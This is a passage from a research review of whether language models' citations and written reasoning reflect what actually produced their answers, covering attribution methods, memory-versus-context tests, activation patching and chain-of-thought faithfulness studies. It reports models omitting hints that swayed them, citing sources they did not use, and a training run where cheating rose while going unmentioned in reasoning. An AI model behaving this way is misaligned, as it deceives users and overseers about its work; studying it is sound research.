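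*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar gap in how these agents reason. A judge model checked whether an agent's reasoning properly used the text it had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a version of Search-R1 scored only 0.56 out of 1, and a version of ReSearch scored 0.59. Adding rewards for reasoning that followed from the evidence improved the score by around 14% over Search-R1, and the answers also became more accurate.

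Developers can reward good citations directly as well. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions that they had broken down into separate facts. A fact counted only if the agent named the people or things involved, cited web pages that supported it, and connected it to the final answer. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts that counted ÷ highest share among attempts at the same question)

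On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, their larger agent scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for one rewarded only for correct answers. But the larger agent's additional rewards were for citation correctness, so an agent that already knew the answer could search for pages that supported it and still earn the full reward.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting probe in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. Nobody has shown that this works. The researchers always put the planted words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore stray words there without getting any better at citing the source it used.

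### Larger and newer models

No published planting probe seems to cover the largest current models. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test something slightly different.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a system designed to correct its own citations. GPT-5.5 did better on the official leaderboard for scientific question answering, but it scored only 0.417 for how well the cited text supported its answers, while the self-correcting system scored 0.758. The paper concludes that the large models wrote mostly from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, since a statement can't have come entirely from a document that doesn't support it. But the test measured only whether the cited text supported the answers, so it can't show whether the well-supported answers came from the documents.

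In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when outside information has changed their answer. They gave eleven leading models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, each with an answer suggested by a user. Each model had to finish with a line naming any information its answer depended on. The researchers then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four attempts without it.

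| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that was not influential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |

The second column of percentages is closer to the problem of unfaithful citations, because it concerns models crediting a suggestion that didn't change their answer. The two newest models do well on this measure, but it includes cases where the model rejected the suggestion, which makes the mistake easy to avoid. These models more often failed to mention a suggestion that had changed their answer.

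The researchers gave retrieved documents to Qwen3-8B but not to these large models. The documents included passages that argued for a wrong answer, and Qwen3-8B tended to credit the passage even when it would have given the same answer without it. To correct this, they trained the model on its own answers, changing only the final line so that it credited a source when removing that source would have changed the answer. Its accuracy at judging whether a passage had influenced its answer, averaged across influential and non-influential cases, rose from 66% to between 77% and 84%. Guessing would score 50%. Training it only on users' suggestions made it worse at judging the passages.

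## What do measurements of cause show about a model's citations?

The planting probe tests whether a citation moves. In a removal test, researchers delete a document and check whether the model becomes less likely to give the same answer. This works well when only one document contains the fact and the model hasn't already learned it. But retrieved documents often repeat each other, and the model may already have learned the fact, so the test can give the same result whichever source the model used. Researchers can also intervene inside the model.

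### Removing parts of the context

The simplest removal test, called leave-one-out, deletes one document at a time. Researchers keep the model's original answer and compute the probability the model assigns to it with and without each document. If the probability falls sharply when a document is removed, the answer depended on that document.

Testing every sentence of a long context this way takes one run of the model per sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper method:

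1. Delete a random selection of sentences, giving each one a 50% chance of staying, and compute the probability *p* of the original answer.
2. Repeat this with different random selections, usually at least 32 times.
3. Fit a formula that predicts *p* from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

Here *v* is 1 if a sentence was kept and 0 if it was deleted, *b* is a constant, and *d* is the number of sentences. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which is easier to predict than *p* because it has no upper or lower limit. Each sentence's weight *w* is its score. A weight of 2 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

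ContextCite does well when one part of the context has a large effect. In one test, the researchers hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3-8B wrote that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but no sentence in the Wikipedia article it had been given scored above 0.04, meaning that no single sentence raised the odds of that statement by more than about 4%. The model may have been able to answer without the article, or the article may have mentioned the party so often that no single sentence mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence that supports the answer can score low for either reason. They also note that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old",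 the second sentence may get no source because it follows from the first.

Later researchers have mostly found ways to make these measurements with less computation or extended them. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with shortcuts such as using a smaller model in place of the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effects of deletions from attention, the model's internal weighting of earlier words. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back through earlier turns of a conversation. It found that attention took one run of the model per calculation, compared with 64 for ContextCite. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once.

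### Two documents and a memory

Suppose a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and two documents in its context, A and B, contain this fact. A second model is identical except that it never learned the fact in training. The table gives invented probabilities that each model answers "Berlin".

| Documents in the context | Model that learned the fact | Model that never learned it |
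|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99% | 98% |
| A only | 98% | 97% |
| B only | 98% | 97% |
| Neither | 95% | 2% |

Document A, document B and parametric memory all support the first model's answer. Removing any one of them lowers the answer's probability from 99% to 98%, and removing both documents lowers it to 95%. The probability falls sharply only when all three are gone. Someone who deleted one document at a time would conclude that neither made much difference.

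ContextCite does a little better because it sometimes deletes both documents. Without the adjustment that shrinks small weights, it would give each document a score of 0.83 for the first model and 3.89 for the second. If only one document had stated the fact, its score for the second model would have been 7.37, so adding a copy roughly halves the score. The formula also becomes less accurate. It predicts that the second model will answer "Berlin" 85% of the time with one document, but the true figure is 97%. The error arises because the formula adds the same amount for a document whether or not the other is present.

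The table could be the same whether the first model copied "Berlin" from document A alone or recalled it from memory and ignored both documents, because the table shows what happens when one source is missing and another can supply the answer.

An answer depends on a document if it would change without that document. A model uses a document if the document helped produce the answer on that occasion. In this example, the model may have used document A even though the answer didn't depend on that document.

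Lawyers and philosophers know that the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, can fail when something else would have led to the same outcome. If two people fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither shot counts as a cause under the test, because the victim would have died from the other. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives another example, in which a lender rejects Alice because she is a woman and never checks her credit. Her credit is bad, so she would have been rejected even if she were a man. Her gender therefore doesn't count as a cause under the test, although it is why she was rejected.

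One solution, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, is to hold fixed something that happened while changing the suspected cause. Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fixed, changing her gender gets her the loan, but improving her credit doesn't. To do the same with a language model, researchers would have to hold some of its internal activity fixed while changing a document, which they can't do by deleting text from the context.

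### When real documents repeat a fact

Copies are common in real sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. Long documents also repeat information. In one report from *One Fact, Many Places*, a study by Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), two pages each have both a chart and a sentence giving the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections.

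Yuan and colleagues gave four models sets of six pages that contained a fact and at least one copy of it. They covered the passage that a benchmark listed as the source, then covered every copy they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the models' correct answers remained when only the listed passage was covered, but not when every copy was. For these answers, covering only the listed passage would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need the document. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test. The researchers also chose facts that had copies.

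They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a copy was present, the listed passage got about a third of the score of a passage with no copies. The copies together got about as much as a single unique passage, so the credit was split as in the Berlin example. Covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document, but Yuan and colleagues note that it can't show which copy the model read.

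*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests whether methods of measuring cause, including its own method, RISE, split credit between copies of the same information or give it all to one. Giving all the credit to one copy makes the result easier to read, but the model may not have used that copy.

A page's format can also affect how often a model cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found 113 pairs of web pages that supported the same fact in searches by GPT-5.4. They rewrote one page in each pair as either continuous prose or structured text with headings and lists, then had the model answer again with everything else unchanged. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer than the prose version. For one pair about passport rules, GPT-5.4 never cited the rewritten page when it was in prose, but cited it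 three or four times per answer when it was structured. It cited the unchanged page every time.

The two versions also differed slightly in wording, so layout may not be the only reason. Selvam and Ghosh measured which pages GPT-5.4 cited, not which it used, so perhaps it also drew more on the structured pages. But when several pages support a fact, a reader who sees one cited can't assume that the model relied on it more than the others. When the researchers repeated some of the tests without changing anything, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page came out differently, so a single comparison before and after a change is weak evidence.

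### Separating memory from context

Memory is a harder problem than copies because researchers can't simply delete it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) added knowledge instead. They trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each. Three passages came from those texts and three drew on texts left out of the training. The researchers tried to tell the two kinds apart using scores from four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

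For three of the methods, scores tended to fall after the training. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the passages support the answers as well as they did before. But a removal score should fall when the model needs a passage less. Their test is also limited because a model can still read and use a passage it has seen in training. The result shows that the scores can't identify familiar passages, but it provides little evidence about which source the models used.

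Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed facts instead of deleting them. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the new answer as coming from the context if it gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The four larger models still added a citation to at least 89% of these, though none of the passages still contained the original number.

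The rate depends on how the researchers change the year. For one Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, it rose from 4.6% when they moved the year by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. At first they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so the original year still appeared in titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

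Abbas and colleagues then tested whether other methods could identify the answers from memory. Given one answer from memory and one from the context, leave-one-out scored them in the right order between 54% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. ContextCite did so 51% of the time on the one model they tried. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed year with and without the passages, averaged 79%. But these methods mostly detect whether the model knew the fact. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original year without any passages for 220 answers, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

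Those 191 answers show that a model can have a fact in memory and still answer from a document. But, as in the test that called London the capital of Poland, an answer shows its source only when memory and context conflict, and the conflict may change which one the model uses. The rates therefore measure how often models answer from memory when an altered document contradicts it. The share of ordinary answers that come from memory could be higher or lower.

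The researchers also found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim couldn't identify which answers came from the model's memory. The software probably failed to detect the altered numbers in the passages. The researchers blame post-rationalization, but that can't explain this result, because the passages no longer agreed with those answers.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to infer an answer's source from a model's internal activity. When memory and context could both supply the answer, its classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. This suggests models usually take the answer from the context when it is there. But the classifier did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, so it may partly be detecting matching words.

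### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation patching lets researchers change one part of a model's processing without changing the text. In van Dort and Heuss's experiment, the relevant document might say that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, while the distractor stated an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They prompted the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

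They copied activity from one run into the other and calculated how far this moved the model's inclination to cite, its score for a bracket minus its score for a full stop:

patching score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Suppose the inclination is 4 with the relevant document and −6 with the distractor. If copying one part's activity from the relevant run into the distractor run raises the inclination to 1, the patching score is (1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.7, which means that part restored 70% of the difference. Researchers can also copy activity from the distractor run into the relevant run to see whether the citation disappears.

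The model seems to start matching names in the first layer, where it processes "Uganda" in the document. It later passes the result to "Uganda" in the question, apparently marking it as a name that the document also contains. Many parts of the middle layers then affect whether the model cites. One is an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in layer 15. Replacing its output with the output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour.

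The 60% figure doesn't measure how much the head contributes to the citation. Restoring one head in the distractor run usually recovered only 10% to 30% of the difference. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model cites only when several conditions hold together, so damaging one part can stop the citation, but repairing one part can't restore it. In the Berlin example, by contrast, any one support was enough, so removing one did little. In both cases, the effect of changing one part is a poor measure of its contribution.

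### Is citing separate from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model cites through a separate shortcut that runs in parallel with answering, mainly because activity at the answer word was not among the most decisive influences on the citation. Weakening the parts of the model involved in citing also removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and made the answers only slightly less accurate.

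But they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, and that process may overlap with the one that produces citations. To read Uganda's capital from a document, a model first has to find Uganda in it, so the same matching of names could help it both answer and cite. The distractor documents can't show whether the name alone is enough to produce a citation, because they contained neither the name nor the answer. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would test this.

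The evidence about the answer word is also mixed. Van Dort and Heuss report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens and describe the model as gathering earlier signals there before it cites. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the answer word matters little, even if other places matter more. The information could also be in several places at once, so changing only one would have little effect, just as deleting one of two matching documents does. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes how models recall facts this way.

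Other evidence suggests that recalling facts can help a model cite correctly. *FACTUM* (2026) examined the feed-forward parts of models as the models wrote long reports. These parts apply much of what a model learned in training, and strong activity in them was associated with correct citations. This suggests that a model's stored knowledge and its citations aren't simply in competition, though it doesn't show that the citations were faithful.

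It isn't clear how far the shortcut applies beyond the questions van Dort and Heuss tested. They used one small model, gave it one document per question, and asked only for single facts. For the patching, they used only questions that fitted one sentence template and where the model clearly preferred to cite in one run and not to cite in the other. Their measure also can't always distinguish a part of the model that encourages a citation from one that discourages ending the sentence.

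Another test of the same parts of the model used 6,808 questions that required several documents. An answer counted as correct only if it cited every document it needed and no others, and only 0.1% of the model's answers did. Strengthening the parts involved in citing raised the rate more than 20-fold, but only to 2.4%. Some near misses may have failed because of their format, such as "from Document 1" in place of a number in brackets. Even so, the model did so badly before the strengthening that the test provides little evidence about how a more capable system chooses between documents.

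The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. If these parts only controlled citations, strengthening them shouldn't have improved the answers. They may also help the model use its documents, or strengthening them may have made the model phrase answers in a way the scoring software recognized more easily. Van Dort and Heuss propose tracing how the model answers and how it cites, then comparing the two. Until someone does, their results are good evidence that matching names influences citations, but only weak evidence that citing is separate from answering.

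## Are a model's stated reasons also written after the answer?

Language models give reasons as well as sources for their answers. Many write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Models can also explain an answer afterward if a user asks.

An explanation written after the answer may be accurate, but it can't have caused the answer, just as a shopper's reply to the interviewer couldn't have caused the choice of stockings. A chain of thought is harder to judge because it is already in the model's context when the model writes the answer. The model may have used that text to work out the answer, or it may have favoured the answer from the start and written an argument for it.

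Whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends heavily on the question. Models tend to need it for problems with several steps, but often don't need it when they can recall the answer.

### Explanations on request

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a requested explanation can't describe how a model produced its answer. When a user asks for one, the model predicts one token after another, just as it did to produce the answer. A true explanation, in Sarkar's sense, would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal activity behind the answer. If the model can't consult these, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain.

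One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyer treated this reply as a check on the first answer, although both came from the same model.

Anthropic's study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 supports Sarkar's argument. One path inside the model estimates the sum, and another finds its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Claude said it had carried the one, which also gives 95, so the researchers had to look inside the model to discover that its explanation didn't match its computation.

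Researchers can also plant a cause and check whether the model reports it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted instructions into a model's reasoning to leave something out of its answer, such as to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. This planted reasoning came before the answers and affected them, but the models' later explanations didn't disclose it.

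Still, Sarkar's argument shows only that a model has no record of its own processing to look up. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so training that changes how a model decides could also change how it describes its decisions. Researchers can test whether that makes its descriptions accurate.

Sarkar also counts links to web sources as true explanations, because they rely on something outside the model. The planting probe gives a reason to doubt this, since a model may choose which page to cite by matching words.

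### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran the first well-known test of whether a chain of thought leaves out a cause. They added cues that pointed towards a particular answer, and these biased the models' answers. The models then wrote convincing arguments for those answers without mentioning the cues. Nisbett and Wilson's students did much the same when they explained why they had said "Tide".

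In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites this result as evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

Newer tests have found much more disclosure, but mostly in text that users may not see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested in 10,506 cases, and failed to acknowledge the hint anywhere in only 11.8% of them. However, checking only the final answer text would have missed more than half of the cases. Where the models acknowledged the hint depended on its type. When the hint was a professor's opinion,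 they acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. For hints that Young labels "unethical", they acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. Those figures are rough because they come from keyword matching. The overall disclosure rate also depended on the grader. It was 69.7% with an AI judge and 82.6% with a system that combined text patterns with another model. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results is risky because the studies used different models and hints and may have counted different things as a disclosure.

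A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it can note that a professor prefers option B, then argue for B as if the professor's opinion hadn't mattered.

Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the model wrote its reasons after settling on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might work. The hint could lead the model into reasoning that it would otherwise reject as illogical, or it could slightly bias many steps without being mentioned. In both cases, the reasoning might still have produced the answer. The account would be incomplete, like that of a juror who honestly describes weighing the evidence but doesn't know that the defendant's accent affected how they weighed it.

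Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on the written reasoning cut the model's use of cheating-related terms by 61%. In the same run, signs of actual cheating rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

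### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the answer inside the model before it writes any reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did this with five fairly small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

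Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the final colon, then let it write its reasoning and answer. They averaged the activity from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

**w** = average activity before "yes" − average activity before "no"

For each new question, they scored how closely the activity at the colon lined up with **w**. They then compared random pairs of questions, one that the model answered "yes" and one that it answered "no". Guessing would put the "yes" question higher 50% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, the "yes" question scored higher 99.9% of the time for anachronisms, but only 87.8% of the time for logic. The other four models ranged from 98.8% to 100% for anachronisms and from 69% to 78% for logic.

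The test must have predicted Gemma 2 9B's mistakes on the anachronism questions as well as its correct answers. The model got 87.8% of those questions right, so a test that detected only the correct answer would have scored about 88%, but this one scored 99.9%.

The logic questions were harder to predict, probably because the models hadn't worked out the answers yet. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

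Predicting an answer doesn't prove that the model has settled on it, so the researchers added multiples of **w** to the model's activity while it wrote, or subtracted them. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally large changes in random directions. One steered model supported its new answer about a sentence on sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which the researchers call confabulation. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

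The limes example is good evidence that an answer can change without the written reasons changing to match. But the researchers kept steering until the model had finished its answer, so, as they acknowledge, they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no" at the end. Many of the steered arguments were also incoherent. In a sample of 200 that an AI judge classified, 108 combined a false statement with a conclusion that didn't follow, compared with 47 that fitted the definition of confabulation and 40 that were like the limes example. That weakens the researchers' argument that steering left the models' ability to reason intact.

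The same study contains evidence that the early answers were strong first inclinations rather than settled decisions. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models rarely needed the written reasoning. But when the researchers replaced it with a similar argument for the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, depending on the model, even though the researchers could predict the original answers almost perfectly.

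The result may not apply to the reasoning models that companies now sell. When the researchers repeated the experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the answer was much harder to predict for every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly worked. They suggest that the written reasoning does more to determine the answer in these models. They also expect that such a model will sometimes produce a justification for an answer it has already reached, because working everything out again would be inefficient.

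### When a model needs its reasoning

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) compares a chain of thought to a press release issued after the decision. That comparison may be fair for an answer about anachronisms, but it fits long arithmetic poorly.

A model does a limited amount of processing for each token. That is enough to recall that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. But if a shop receives 14 boxes of 24 eggs and 37 eggs break, a small model may be unable to work out in one step that 299 unbroken eggs remain. If it first writes "14 × 24 = 336", it can read 336 back from its context and subtract 37, so the text serves as working memory. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and research showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

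Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes counting a step as irrelevant if the model would give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. Lanham and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, replaced it with filler or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. They found signs that the answers often didn't depend on the reasoning, especially in larger models.

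In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) compared two of these changes on school maths problems and on yes-or-no questions that require combining a few facts. In the first, they replaced one step with an irrelevant fact and let the model continue writing. In the second, they removed that step and everything after it, so the model had to answer at once. The last two columns of the table show their scores converted into how many times less likely the original answer became, on average.

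| Model and questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | One step replaced | Rest of reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, maths | 8% | 50% | 3.2 times | 52 times |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 17% | 90% | 1.8 times | 32 times |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 33% | 90% | 1.8 times | 13 times |
| Mistral-7B, yes or no | 72% | 77% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 40% | 87% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
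| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 57% | 87% | 1.0 times | 1.2 times |

The maths answers clearly depended on the reasoning as a whole, but much less on any one step. If a model can keep writing after a step that makes no sense, it can go back to the question and recalculate the missing number. The two documents that both name Berlin pose the same problem.

The results on yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret. Reasoning greatly improved the two Qwen models' accuracy, yet removing most of the reasoning barely affected their answers. Part of the improvement may not be real. Qwen3-8B scored 40% without reasoning, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the software couldn't read some of its answers.

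Swaroop and colleagues then trained the models on examples in which replacing a step had changed what followed. For the yes-or-no questions, their measure of dependence on single steps increased by a factor of about 5 to 18. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's score on maths fell from 50% to 41%. It is also debatable whether greater dependence is an improvement. A model depends more on its text if an irrelevant sentence can lead it astray, but a person checking a sum would be right to ignore that sentence.

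Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried a similar test on a larger scale. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They counted how often the error led it to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
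| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu altered the maths problems in a different way from the others, so they also ran a fairer comparison between school maths and the harder arithmetic from BBH. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in school maths and 64.5% of the time in BBH arithmetic. They conclude that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks and relies on it for hard ones.

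The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Gemma could rewrite the rest of the calculation after the altered step, so its correct answers on school maths don't show that it didn't need written reasoning. The models in *LIFT* did badly on similar problems without written reasoning.

Following an error isn't always a sign of reasoning either. Some of the alterations asserted a wrong answer outright, such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", and a model that is unsure may defer to a confident statement in its context. Among the exam subjects, Gemma followed the error most often on "global facts" (53.7%), which mainly tests knowledge. The figure for BBH may also be too high. In one group of those cases, human annotators judged that 40% of the answers counted as following the error hadn't adopted it.

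### The same questions in eight languages

Comparing easy and hard questions has an obvious weakness, because the questions themselves are different. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using professional translations of the same exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. A large public collection of web text contains about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and only about 43,000 of Yoruba, so a model has had far less chance to learn facts in Yoruba. Algebra problems, however, have to be worked out in any language.

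The researchers therefore predicted that models would depend more on their reasoning in languages with little text, but mainly for knowledge questions. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, relied on knowledge, and the other half were mathematics and logic. In one of their four tests, they replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, such as "from" with "to", and measured the probability of the original answer before and after.

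For knowledge questions, this lowered the probability of 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. A relative fall of about 1% was enough to count, so most of those answers may not have changed. But actual changes showed the same pattern. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For mathematics and logic, the numbers were 73 and 40.

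When a mistake affected a knowledge answer, it lowered the probability by a similar amount in every language, but mistakes affected more answers in languages with less text. We would expect this if a model either recalls an answer or doesn't, and relies on its reasoning when it doesn't.

The models' confidence fits that account less well. They were less confident in the languages where they relied more on reasoning. But within any one language, their less confident answers didn't depend more on the reasoning than their confident ones did. Low confidence in a particular answer is therefore weak evidence that the model needed reasoning to reach it.

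The results are also uncertain because the models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and they might have behaved differently on the rest. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was in the same direction in every check on the one-word mistakes, but in three of the stricter checks it was small enough to be due to chance.

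If Resck and colleagues are right, a chain of thought reveals least about where an answer came from when the fact is among the best known. The same may be true of citations, although this study didn't test documents. A model that can already name the capital of Germany has little need for an argument or a document.

### Asking models for their decision weights

Some explanations given without a chain of thought are fairly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked the models to describe those preferences. One of the researchers, Adam Morris, also led the study of how people choose homes and films.

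The researchers made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

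The models learned the preferences well. The weights the researchers estimated from the models' new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked each model, in a new session with no choices in its context, how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the model actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

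Common sense can't explain this, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models, without the training, gave reports that barely correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test of doing better than an outsider.

The researchers next gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of accurate reporting, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the models' figures are calculated from 500 attributes pooled across 100 kinds of decision.

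Training in reporting also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't created, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights, because a model's existing idea of what Jean Valjean would like is largely common sense, and an outsider might guess it too.

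These results are hard to reconcile with the title of Sarkar's paper. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models observed their own processing. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have made it more likely to say that low ceilings matter, without any connection between the two when it answers. Then its report would be accurate because the same training produced both the choices and the report. A user could still rely on the report to learn the model's preferences, at least until further training changed either the choices or the report without changing the other.

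*Worth the Weight* compared models and people directly by having both choose between homes that differed in six attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The two studies included 436 people. GPT-4o's reports reflected its choices less accurately than people's did. Three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people. If the models still had access to their earlier choices when they reported the weights, they could have inferred the weights from those choices, as Morris and colleagues' paid observers tried to do. Plunkett and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by using fresh sessions.

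Both experiments asked about attributes that were listed in the question and that anyone would accept as reasons. The hint studies concern influences that a model has less reason to mention, such as a professor's opinion, so models could be good at reporting one kind of influence and bad at reporting the other. Researchers could test this fairly easily with Plunkett and colleagues' method by training a model to favour whichever home appears first, then asking it how much the order matters.

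## How closely do models resemble people who defend swapped choices?

Researchers can repeat the card trick on a language model by telling it that it chose an option it had rejected, or by writing a false answer into its side of the conversation. Models sometimes defend the false choice with fluent reasons, much as people do. But a model can usually reread what it chose, and its training may incline it to agree with users, so similar behaviour can have different causes in models and people.

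### Swapped ratings

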